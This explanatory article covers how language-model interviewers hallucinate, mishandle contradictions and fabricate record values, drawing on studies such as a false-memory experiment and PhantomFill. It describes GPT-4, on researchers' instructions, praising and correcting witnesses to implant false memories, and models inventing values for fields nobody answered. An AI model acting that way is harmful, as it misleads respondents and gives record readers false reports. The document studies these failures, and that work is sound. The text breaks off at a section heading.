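# Hallucination and contradiction when language models gather structured information from people

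## What it means for a language model to gather structured information

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Clinics, charities and companies now use these models to interview people and turn their answers into records with fixed fields, such as a date of birth or a phone number. Elicitation means getting information from a person by asking questions. In an interview, the model is called the interviewer model and the person is called the respondent. The resulting record consists of fields and their values. A schema specifies beforehand which fields the record has, which fields are required and what values each may take.

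*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Hippocratic AI phones patients for clinical intake and fills in forms from what they say. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent for benefit enrolment, now in a pilot in rural India, that signs up Hindi-speaking mothers for a maternal health programme. In *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about a website the client wanted, and the best model uncovered only 32% of the requirements the client had left unstated. Survey researchers use interviewer models to ask participants open questions and follow up on the answers.

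In all of these settings, somebody later acts on the record, usually without having heard the conversation. Dalmia and colleagues point out that administrators allocate resources based on enrolment records, so an incorrect field leads to mistakes in the service provided.

### From question to record

An interview of this kind is a loop. FormBharo makes a good illustration because its designers gave each step to a separate component:

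1. The interviewer model asks a question.
2. The respondent answers. On a phone call, a speech-to-text system turns the sound into a transcript.
3. A language model reads the transcript together with the earlier conversation and picks out a value for every field the answer fills. This step is extraction. A caller who answers two questions in one breath fills two fields.
4. The software writes the values into the record, in FormBharo's case after fixed rules have checked them.
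5. The software chooses the next question from what the record still lacks, a second language model phrases it, and the loop starts again.

Each step works on the output of the step before, so errors in one step affect the next. When Dalmia and colleagues gave the model GPT-5.5 perfect transcripts of simulated enrolment calls, it captured 99.95% of the form's fields correctly. With transcripts from three real speech-to-text systems, it captured between 84.7% and 90.0%. Errors also affect which questions the caller hears. FormBharo asks for the month of pregnancy if the caller is pregnant, and otherwise asks for the name of her recently born child. If the value in the pregnancy field is wrong, the caller doesn't hear the question that should have come next.

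### An invented call

The following invented call is simple enough to illustrate every kind of failure. A clinic's interviewer model must fill five fields: pregnant, months pregnant, medicines, allergies and phone number. The medicines field covers anything the caller takes regularly or stopped taking within the past month.

The model asks whether the caller is pregnant, and she says yes. It asks how many months, and she says five. Before the next question, she says she counted wrong and it is six. When the model asks about medicines, she says she takes none. She then gives her phone number, 555 0142, and asks the clinic not to ring before four. She will be at the pharmacy, she explains, because her blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday. The model thanks her and ends the call without having asked about allergies.

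### The record as a dialogue state

Researchers who build booking and enquiry systems have a standard way to write down what such a conversation has established so far. They call it the dialogue state, and they call a field a slot. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Dialogue State Tracking Models through LLM-backed User-Agents Simulation*, describe the state after turn $t$ as a set that joins each field to its current value. In slightly simplified notation:

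$$y_t = \{(s,\ v_t(s)) : s \in \mathcal{S}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of fields in the schema, and $v_t(s)$ is the value that the conversation up to turn $t$ gives to field $s$. A field that nobody has mentioned gets the value "NONE". The state is cumulative. Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, express this as a revision at each turn, which in the same letters is

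$$y_t = \text{update}(y_{t-1}, \hat{y}_t)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ contains only the changes that the latest turn brings. After the caller's second answer, the state of the clinic call is (pregnant, yes), (months pregnant, 5) and "NONE" for the other three fields. Her correction supplies the single change (months pregnant, 6), the function overwrites the old value, and everything else stays as it was.

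The formula handles the correction well but the tablets badly, because it allows only one value per field. If the remark about the pharmacy counts as a change, "blood-pressure tablets" replaces "no medicines"; otherwise, "no medicines" stands. Either way, the record doesn't show that the caller gave two conflicting answers. A schema can record the conflict, but only if someone designs it to.

"NONE" means that a field has not come up, but it can be confused with an answer. In a medical record, "none" under medicines means that the patient takes no medicines. To keep the two apart, a schema needs an escape value, a permitted entry such as "unknown" or null that lets the model leave a field unanswered. Mukherjee and colleagues reserve the symbol ⊥ for an unfilled field, and FormBharo's extraction step has a separate flag for a caller who declines an optional question or does not know the answer.

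Language models can record an answer when the user has said nothing on the topic. When Heck and colleagues tested ChatGPT in January 2023, one user asked only for a taxi from a pizza restaurant, and the model recorded that this user had no preference about hotels or attractions. Such "don't care" entries made up about 35% of the cases in which ChatGPT filled a field it should have left at "NONE", compared with 5% for a specialised system.

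Classical dialogue systems update an explicit state before they act, but a general-purpose language model can act directly on the accumulating conversation without keeping one (Dokme and Heck, 2026, *Lost with a Map*). Its final record still fits the formula for a dialogue state, and researchers can score it as one.

The scoring method changes the results a great deal. The usual measure, joint goal accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if every pair in the state is correct. Heck and colleagues report 31.5% for ChatGPT on this measure, and close to 60% for the best systems with task-specific training. Mukherjee and colleagues count single fields instead. Their reviewers audited 2.5% of Hippocratic AI's live calls in two periods in late 2025 and corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields. They corrected at least one field in 0.58% and 0.44% of the audited calls. Percentages with different denominators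 are not comparable, and the systems are also years apart.

### Hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which it calls the standard definition. For a dialogue system, the source is the conversation so far, sometimes with outside documents added. Unfaithful content is intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination if the source neither supports it nor rules it out. If the clinic's record listed the caller as eight months pregnant, the error would be intrinsic, because it would contradict what she said. An entry of "no allergies" is extrinsic, because nothing she said supports or contradicts it.

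Unsupported content can be true, which makes it harder to spot. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. In one of the paper's examples, an early language model correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the year appears nowhere in the article. The annotators found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of it was unsupported, and over 90% of the unsupported content was wrong. An unsupported "No allergies" would probably be right more often, since many callers have none. But it would still be a guess, and it would be wrong for callers with allergies, the people the field exists for.

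Papers define the technical terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and counts text that the input does not support as "intrinsic". An invented allergy entry can therefore be called either intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on the paper. It is safer to ask whether a value conflicts with the conversation or lacks support in it. A fabricated value is one in the record that nothing the respondent said supports.

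That definition takes the respondent's words as the standard, but other standards are possible. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that a claim is true, false or unknown only relative to a stated reference and a rule for settling conflicts within it. For the clinic call, the reference could be the transcript, the caller's actual words, or the facts of her pregnancy. If the speech-to-text system transcribed "six" as "sixteen", a record of sixteen months would match the transcript but not what the caller said. If she has miscounted again and is seven months pregnant, a record of six months would match her words but be medically wrong. The interviewer model can be held responsible for a mismatch between the caller's words and the record, but much less for one between her words and the facts.

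The rule for conflicts matters just as much. "Five months" is false only if a correction overrides what it corrects; otherwise, the conversation supports five and six equally.

Liu and colleagues count output as hallucinated only if it contains a false claim. Whether this woman has allergies is unknown, so the entry "no allergies" doesn't count as a hallucination when taken as a claim about her body. But a clinic reads the entry as a report of what she told them, which is the reading that matters for a record, and that report is false because she never said she had no allergies.

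### Contradiction, update and self-contradiction

Two statements contradict each other when they are about the same thing at the same time and cannot both be true. These conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of something simultaneously and "in the same respect" (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction*, 2006). De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning found strict logic too narrow for ordinary language, so in *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008) they require only that the two sentences concern the same event and be extremely unlikely to both be true.

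Whether the caller's two statements about her medicines contradict each other depends on what the clinic's field covers, which she may never have known. If her blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday, she may truthfully say on Thursday that she takes none, and the two statements are compatible as descriptions of that day. But the field covers medicines stopped within the past month, so "none" and "blood-pressure tablets until Monday" cannot both be right answers for it.

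An update is a later statement that is meant to replace an earlier one, and the earlier answer then becomes a superseded value. A self-contradiction is a contradiction between two statements of the same model. Bang and colleagues include inconsistency with a model's own previous outputs in what people commonly call hallucination. The words alone do not settle which of these one is looking at. Take "the caller is five months pregnant" and "the caller is six months pregnant":

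- If the caller gives the first figure early in the call and the second at the end, with no sign that she is correcting herself, she has contradicted herself and somebody needs to ask.
- If she says that she had counted wrong, the second figure is an update. It is also an update if she gives the first in a call in March and the second in a call in April, since both were true when she said them.
- If the interviewer model reads back six months and two questions later speaks of five, the model has contradicted itself, even though the caller was perfectly clear.

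Some of the literature uses "update" more narrowly. In the theory of knowledge bases, which Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (online 2009) helped to shape, an update records a change in the world, and a revision corrects a mistaken belief. The broader sense, which covers both, is convenient for interviews because the field's current value is replaced in either case. The distinction matters when a record keeps dates, because the old value was never true if it was a mistake, but is still true of the earlier date if the world has changed.

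Ordinary texts mix these cases. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictory pairs, mostly from news and Wikipedia, and found that mismatched numbers were the most common type, at 29%. They attribute real contradictions mainly to sources disagreeing and to information changing as more becomes known, as when a death toll rises. An interviewer model has to treat updated information differently from disagreement. If it flags the caller's "five" and "six" as a conflict after she has explained her mistake, it raises a false alarm and makes her answer the same question twice.

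In logic, "she is pregnant" and "she is not pregnant" are contradictories, so exactly one is true. "Five months" and "six months" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Ruling out one number therefore does not establish the other, so when the caller has given both without explanation, it is better to ask "How many months?" than "Five or six?"

### Two records of the same call

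A correct record of the clinic call has gaps in it. A plausible wrong record looks finished:

| Field | Correct record | Wrong record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | yes | yes | |
| Months pregnant | 6 | 5 | superseded value |
| Medicines | unresolved: "none", but blood-pressure tablets ran out on Monday | none | unresolved contradiction; omission of the tablets |
| Allergies | unknown, not asked | none | fabricated value |
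| Phone number | 555 0142 | 555 0142 | |

An omission is a value the respondent gave that the record lacks. The medicines field has an omission because the caller mentioned her tablets and the record leaves them out. The missing allergy information is not an omission in this sense, because she gave none. The interviewer model failed to ask about allergies, and the extraction then filled the field anyway.

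Every entry in the wrong record is of a permitted type, so a check of the format alone would pass all five. A stricter check could require an evidence span for each value, meaning the respondent's exact words that support it. That would catch the allergy entry, which has no supporting words, but not the other two errors, because the caller did say "five" and did say that she takes no medicines.

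## How a model's questions can put false details into the answers

An evidence span shows that the respondent said something, but not where she got it from. Suppose the interviewer model in the clinic call had asked, for the allergies field, "Apart from penicillin, are you allergic to anything?" and the caller, who had never mentioned penicillin, had said no. The extraction step could then enter a penicillin allergy and cite her "no" as support, so a detail that came from the model would look like something she reported.

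Questions of this kind are leading questions. In *SparkMe*, a study of models that interview workers about their use of AI, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) describe a question as leading if it introduces new content, embeds a presupposition or implicitly evaluates an answer. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The penicillin question presupposes that the caller is allergic to penicillin, and neither answer removes that assumption, since "yes" adds other allergies and "no" means penicillin is the only one. To reject it, the caller would have to notice it and object to the question itself.

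A model's feedback on an answer can introduce errors. If a caller says "penicillin, maybe?" and the model, which has no notes on her, replies that this fits her notes, it has presented her guess as a confirmed fact.

A false detail can also enter the record through a summary. At the end of the call the model might say, "So you're six months pregnant, you have no allergies, and we shouldn't ring before four. Is that right?" Two of these details are correct and the model invented the third, but a single "yes" confirms all three. The caller has then approved a false detail during a step meant to catch errors.

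A respondent who doesn't correct a false detail may know it is wrong but not bother to object. In that case, a plain question later will probably get the correct answer. But she may also come to believe the detail, and then she will repeat it when asked again.

### The robbery experiment

Psychologists have studied this second possibility since the 1970s. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used "hit", "bumped" or another verb. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, applied the method to chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024).

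They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. It lasted two and a half minutes, and viewers could not pause it. After a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly split them into four groups of 50:

- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- The scripted-chatbot group got the same 25 questions from a chatbot, which moved on after each answer without comment.
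- The generative-chatbot group also got the same questions, but the language model GPT-4 commented on the answers.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", though none of them had one.

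GPT-4 had instructions to treat the false version as correct, so it praised participants who went along with it and corrected those who didn't. When one participant said yes to the camera question, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct, that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and that such attention to detail was "commendable". Another participant was not sure there had been a robber with a tattoo. The chatbot answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

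After a second break, everyone answered 25 plain follow-up questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were about the planted details, and an answer above 4 to any of those five counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

| Group | False memories the same day | False memories after a week |
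|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the five critical questions, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of participants. The 36.4% means that people in the last group had an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five.

The design separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the feedback. Misleading questions on an ordinary form doubled the rate of false memories, with no AI involved. Putting the same questions into a chat window made no significant difference. GPT-4's comments added almost ten percentage points to the rate, and the generative group differed significantly from both the survey group and the scripted-chatbot group. An interviewer model that never comments on answers would therefore avoid some of this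 harm, but misleading questions would still cause the rest.

After a week, the generative group's rate of false memories had barely changed, while the control group's had nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had begun to confuse what they saw with things they had since read or imagined. The follow-up questionnaire may have contributed, because the control group had already been asked its questions about a car and a tattoo. With the gaps narrowed, only the difference between the generative and control groups was still statistically significant. The false memories lasted, but there is only weak evidence that a generative chatbot does more lasting harm than a paper-style survey.

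People in the generative group were also more confident in their false memories than the control group was, averaging 1.02 against 0.475 on a scale that runs up to 3. Their confidence in their true memories averaged 2.26, so asking respondents how certain they are might catch some planted details, though by no means all.

This experiment measures the effect of a false detail in a question, but not how often a model would put one there unprompted, because the researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and instructed GPT-4 to back them up. The participants were also recalling a robbery they had seen once on silent video, whereas most people know basic facts about their own pregnancy, such as whether they take tablets. Still, suggestion can affect memories of one's own life. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant a memory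 of an invented event, and 30.4% of the 423 people formed one. In a clinic interview, the answers most at risk are probably those people are already vague about, such as when a symptom began or what dose they took.

### Misinformation slipped into a conversation

Much of the same team ran a second experiment without the police setting. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. They then assigned 36 people to each of five conditions: no further contact with the material, an honest AI summary, a misleading AI summary, a discussion with an honest chatbot, or a discussion with a misleading one. The model was GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points (ten real key points and five pieces of misinformation) had appeared in the article.

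Participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones, and were the least confident in what they recalled, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the study, says they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group.

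The summary condition is the closest thing here to an interviewer model reading back a record that contains an invented detail. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in their abstract that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih describes the increase as slight and too small to rule out chance. The evidence that a false summary changes what people remember is therefore weak. The experiment also didn't test how often people say "yes" to a summary containing an error, which is a more immediate worry for a clinic taking calls.

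In an example from the blog post, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article and mentioned rumours that security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. Interviewers generally prefer open questions like this one because they leave the answer to the respondent, but the chatbot had already supplied a false premise as background. Pollsters have long used the same device. Flam reports in *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that Loftus has studied "push polls", which embed misinformation in a survey question.

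Neither experiment seems to have had a direct replication. There is also evidence that a chatbot can help memory if its questions are carefully chosen. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, mock witnesses gave a first account to a closely managed chatbot, to a person, or not at all. A week later, human interviewers questioned everyone. Those who had given an early account, whether to the chatbot or to a person, remembered more and were more accurate.

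### How often models ask leading questions unprompted

Several studies are relevant, although none directly counts false presuppositions. The closest is an audit by Anugraha and colleagues of interviews with 70 workers. Their own system, SparkMe, interviewed half of the workers, and MimiTalk, an existing commercial system, interviewed the other half. A scoring model graded each question for leading content on a three-point scale, where 3 is best. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. If most of the questions that scored below 3 lost only one point, they made up about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's. Only two SparkMe questions and three MimiTalk questions got the lowest grade.

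These figures are reassuring but uncertain, because a model did the grading and the researchers had merged the top three grades of a five-point scale into one. One of the questions with the lowest grade was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" This is a fair follow-up if the participant had just said that none were suitable, but if he had said that *most* were unsuitable, it attributes to him a claim he didn't make. An audit for false details therefore has to compare each question with everything the participant said before it.

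Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts preferred SparkMe's follow-up questions but said some were long, had several parts or were heavily framed. A model that adapts its questions to the answers has more chances to introduce details that the person did not give.

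The same tension arises in software projects when an analyst interviews clients about what a program should do. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 such interviews with students playing clients from a hair salon or a ski resort. They sorted the model's questions by how much each drew on the conversation. With a three-sentence prompt, 15.3% of the questions introduced something the client had not mentioned, such as loyalty programmes. With a longer prompt containing interview guidelines, the share fell to 10.4%. The short prompt also produced more follow-up questions about what the client had already said. Korn and colleagues note that the model's suggestions sometimes influenced where the conversation went.

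Whether it is acceptable for a model to suggest an answer depends on whether the field holds a preference or a fact. Suggestions can be useful when the model is gathering requirements for software. A salon owner may not realise she wants appointment reminders until someone mentions them, but the wish is then really hers. Whether the clinic's caller has a penicillin allergy, however, doesn't depend on what the model mentions.

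Sometimes a model invents details because the respondent asks it for an answer. One of the students asked what the project would cost, and the model gave an estimate without a reliable basis. Another was unsure how customers should make a booking and asked for help, so the model wrote out the process step by step. Neither case involved a leading question. But if a client accepts the estimate, it can end up in the requirements as her budget, and later readers will assume she set it. The study's main score would not reveal this, because Korn and colleagues checked the interview summaries against a prepared list of requirements, which shows what is missing but not what the model added.

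People also ask bad questions. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions from either ChatGPT, relayed by a researcher, or a human interviewer. ChatGPT asked the types of question that guidelines for interviewing children recommend about as often as the humans did. The children interviewed by ChatGPT gave less false information in total, but only because it asked fewer questions; the amount per question did not differ.

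Fixed questionnaires leave much less room for this kind of error, because a person can check the wording for presuppositions once, before anyone hears it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers for surveys, covers three studies, none of which reported that the interviewer had invented a question or an answer choice, though they may not have looked for this systematically. FormBharo, the benefit-enrolment system, is only partly fixed, because its software picks each question but a language model phrases it.

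### Simulated respondents who go along

Developers often test interviewer models on simulated respondents, which are language models that play a person from a written profile. This is cheap, and the profile supplies the correct answers. But it is a poor way to test the effect of leading questions if the simulated respondent agrees with whatever the interviewer says.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyInterviewee*, call such a simulated patient "Adaptive but Vulnerable". Suppose a patient's profile describes trouble sleeping but doesn't mention medication, and the interviewer refers to medication the patient supposedly mentioned earlier. A vulnerable simulated patient confirms that it takes medication. The effect on a test depends on the scoring. If the developers compare the record with the conversation, the medication entry counts as correct because the patient confirmed it, and the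 leading question isn't penalized. If they compare the record with the profile, the entry counts as an error, though a real patient might have prevented it by denying having mentioned medication.

A respondent who accepts an interviewer model's suggestion can even raise the model's score. Anugraha and colleagues also ran SparkMe on simulated workers and gave it credit for relevant themes beyond the prepared topics. In one published exchange, the interviewer model suggests thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test'" for a legal professional's reasoning. The simulated professional replies that it treats AI as "a deliberate stress test". It is hard to say how much of that theme came from the respondent. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users may respond differently from people, and they also tested the system on people.

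The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to make the patient's facts read-only. Let $T$ be the clinical facts in the profile, $r_t$ the patient's reply at turn $t$, and $\mathcal{C}(r_t)$ the clinical claims in that reply. They require that

$$T \models c \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}(r_t),$$

which means that the profile must support every claim the patient makes. The conversation can change how much the patient reveals and how guarded the patient sounds, but it can't change $T$. If the profile doesn't mention medication, the question stays open however confidently the interviewer asserts it. A separate check then compares each draft reply with these limits.

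In 25-turn interviews built on 30 profiles, two judge models rated from 1 to 5 how well each simulated patient kept to its facts. PsyInterviewee scored 3.96 with one judge and 3.11 with the other. Four earlier designs scored between 2.5 and 3.5 with the first judge and between 2.1 and 2.5 with the second. So the simulated patients that researchers already use are quite easy to lead, and PsyInterviewee, the protected version, still sometimes departs from its facts.

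*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a simulated patient who volunteers too much makes a poor interviewer look good. Its patient simulator first identifies which item in the hidden profile the question is about, then writes a reply from that item alone. If the question matches nothing in the profile, the patient expresses uncertainty or says the symptom is absent. As a side effect, the patient is unlikely to adopt a suggestion that has no basis in the profile. But the patient can also deny something that the profile leaves out, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat missing information as unknown.

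A simulated patient who can't be led creates the opposite problem by making leading questions look harmless. Real people are somewhere in between. Even when GPT-4 pressed them, participants in the robbery experiment accepted a little over a third of the planted details. A realistic simulated respondent would have to accept false details about as often as people do. To set that rate for a clinic call, researchers would need experiments on how readily people accept false suggestions about their own medicines and symptoms.

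## Why models invent values for fields nobody answered

Even if the interviewer model asks no leading questions, the extraction step can fill a field with a value the respondent never gave. In the clinic call, nobody mentioned allergies, yet the wrong record has "none" in that field.

### The possible outcomes for one field

The outcome for a single field depends on whether the respondent gave a value and whether the model entered one.

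| | The model enters a value | The model leaves the field empty |
|---|---|---|
| **The respondent gave a value** | correct entry if they match, wrong value if they don't | omission |
| **The respondent gave no value** | fabricated value | correct blank |

Researchers who test models on documents use similar rules. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests models on filling in forms from PDF files, and distinguishes fields that contain a value, fields that are explicitly null and fields that are missing from the output. Leaving out a field that has a value in the document counts as an omission. Supplying a value when the correct entry is null counts as a hallucination. The paper separates these errors because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination can feed false information into other systems.

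In an unrelated benchmark also named *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) treat a missing field as null, so a model gets credit for a correct blank whether it omits the field or returns null. They describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms.

In an interview, the standard is still what the respondent said, so a recorded penicillin allergy that she never mentioned belongs in the bottom row even if she is allergic.

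The fabrication rate is the share of unanswered fields that the model fills anyway. A low rate can still produce a bad record, as a test on emergency-department notes from Turin shows. Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fill in a 134-item research form from each of 290 notes. Every item allowed the answer "unknown", which was correct 96.4% of the time. The model got 92.0% of the items right, slightly worse than a program that always writes "unknown". From their breakdown of the results,

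$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{fabricated values}}{\text{fabricated values} + \text{correct blanks}} = \frac{5.96}{5.96 + 90.42} \approx 6.2\%$$

Because so many items were blank, this 6.2% amounts to about eight fabricated values per note, compared with about two correct ones. The model fabricated at least 62% of the values it entered. On a short clinic form, by contrast, callers answer most of the questions. If each call left one field unanswered, the same rate would produce one fabricated value in about 16 calls.

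Chatbots have invented values for unanswered fields since they were first used for this work. *SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on transcripts of phone calls between people playing customers and booking agents. When one caller had said only "I'm looking for restaurant", ChatGPT recorded a preference for international food. It got every field right in 13.75% of turns, but in 30.81% when the researchers ignored the fields that should have been empty. If both figures cover the same turns, ChatGPT's only mistakes in about 17% of turns were values for things nobody had discussed.

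Models have improved a lot since then. GPT-5.5 filled in FormBharo's enrolment forms almost perfectly from clean transcripts. But the same model can invent a value every time if the form gives it no other option.

### The PhantomFill experiment

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked models the same unanswerable question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. The inputs were 40 social-media posts. One had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the model could not see the text of any reply. The question was how people were reacting, so any description of their opinions had to be invented. Usman used three formats:

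- **Free text:** the model answered in two to four sentences.
- **Escape values:** the model filled in a record in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **Required fields:** the model had to pick a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction. No field had an escape value.

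Usman tested thirteen models. Nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters, and four were commercial. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. A simple program scored the JSON by checking for concrete values, and a language model judged the free text.

| Model | Free text | Escape values | Required fields |
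|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of answers containing invented content. The low figures for Haiku and Opus in the last column mostly reflect refusals to fill in the form.

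Usman proposes that developers report two numbers for every model. The coerced fabrication rate (CFR) is the share of outputs that contain invented values when the fields are required. The escape utilisation rate (EUR) measures how often a model avoids inventing values when it has an escape:

$$\text{EUR} = 1 - \text{fabrication rate with escape values}$$

GPT-5.5 has a CFR of 100%, the worst possible, and an EUR of 100%, the best possible, so adding an escape value to each field solves the problem for this model. Sonnet has a CFR of 90% but an EUR of only 10%, so the same change would achieve almost nothing.

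GPT-5.5 also provides the clearest evidence that the form itself can cause fabrication. It invented a reaction in 1 of 40 free-text answers and in all 40 answers with required fields, and only the format differed. The format can't be the main cause for most of the other models, because Sonnet and eight of the nine open-weight models invented reactions in at least 82% of their free-text answers. Usman's statement that all nine open-weight models ignore the escape value is a little too strong, because Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of trials when it had one.

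A second test used 20 customer-support tickets. Each listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included a note that the call had no transcript. GPT-5.5 again invented answers in 100% of trials with required fields and in none with free text or escape values. The Claude models invented nothing in any format. Sonnet had described the reactions of a crowd it had no information about in 90% of trials in the earlier test, but here it refused all 20 times to describe the customer. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were not general caution. A model's fabrication rate on one kind of form is evidently a poor predictor of its rate on another.

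### Closed lists and free-text fields

The tickets also show which fields are most at risk. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials. It would call the customer "frustrated", apparently because the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20 trials and never invented a customer quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. (Usman's abstract nevertheless describes GPT-5.5 as quoting customers it never heard.) A free-text field lets the model say that the information is missing, which it can't do with a closed list that lacks an option such as "unknown".

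Closed lists do stop models from entering values that don't exist. In *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), models answered queries about manufacturing by calling software tools that needed identifiers, such as supplier codes. When the models could write any identifier, they made one up in 31 of 72 queries. With closed lists they made up none, because they could only output identifiers on the list. So a closed list of drugs would keep non-existent drugs out of the clinic's allergies field, but the model could still pick penicillin for a caller who never mentioned it.

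### Enforcing the form

In the main PhantomFill test, the schema was only part of the prompt, so a model could ignore it. Many companies also offer constrained decoding, which makes it impossible for the model to break the format. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software converts the schema into a grammar and blocks every token that would violate it. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

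$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A,$$

and zero for every other token.

Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 90%, "no" 8% and "yes" 2% for the caller's allergies. (These numbers are invented, and treat each answer as one token.) If the schema permits only "no" and "yes", their probabilities become 80% and 20%. The model will probably write "no", and the record won't show that "unknown" was by far its most likely answer.

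Ferguson and colleagues point out that without this enforcement, a struggling model can skip a field or enter null instead of having to produce every mandatory field. In their tests, enforcement reduced the share of valid records from 51% to 37%, mainly because every provider rejected one complex schema. That is unlikely to happen with a five-field form.

Usman repeated the social-media test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. Without escape values, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. With escape values, all five fabricated in every trial. None used an escape value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, although two used one a total of 12 times for a field about how controversial the post was.

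Usman concludes that the models use the escape value only when they don't have to give up an answer. A simpler explanation may be that many likes make "positive" an easy guess but give little indication of controversy. Either way, the models could produce the escape value but didn't use it where it mattered.

Telling the model not to guess may not help either. Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null in every field, but the schema didn't allow null, so constrained decoding would have blocked this. These results rest on only ten trials per model, but they suggest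 that an instruction that works when a company tests it in ordinary chat could stop working when the company switches to required fields.

### Refusing to fill in the form

In all 40 trials of the required-fields test, Haiku avoided fabrication by ignoring the form and explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Breaking the format is the right response when the fields cannot be filled in honestly, but software that expects JSON will treat it as a malfunction. Opus handled the support tickets more neatly by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a developer could write software to recognise.

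In the clinic call, if the model refuses to fill in the allergies field and the software rejects the whole output, the clinic also loses the caller's phone number, which the model had right. Developers often handle malformed output by running the model again. If the model was right to refuse the first time, the retries may continue until it invents a value.

### How far these results apply to interviews

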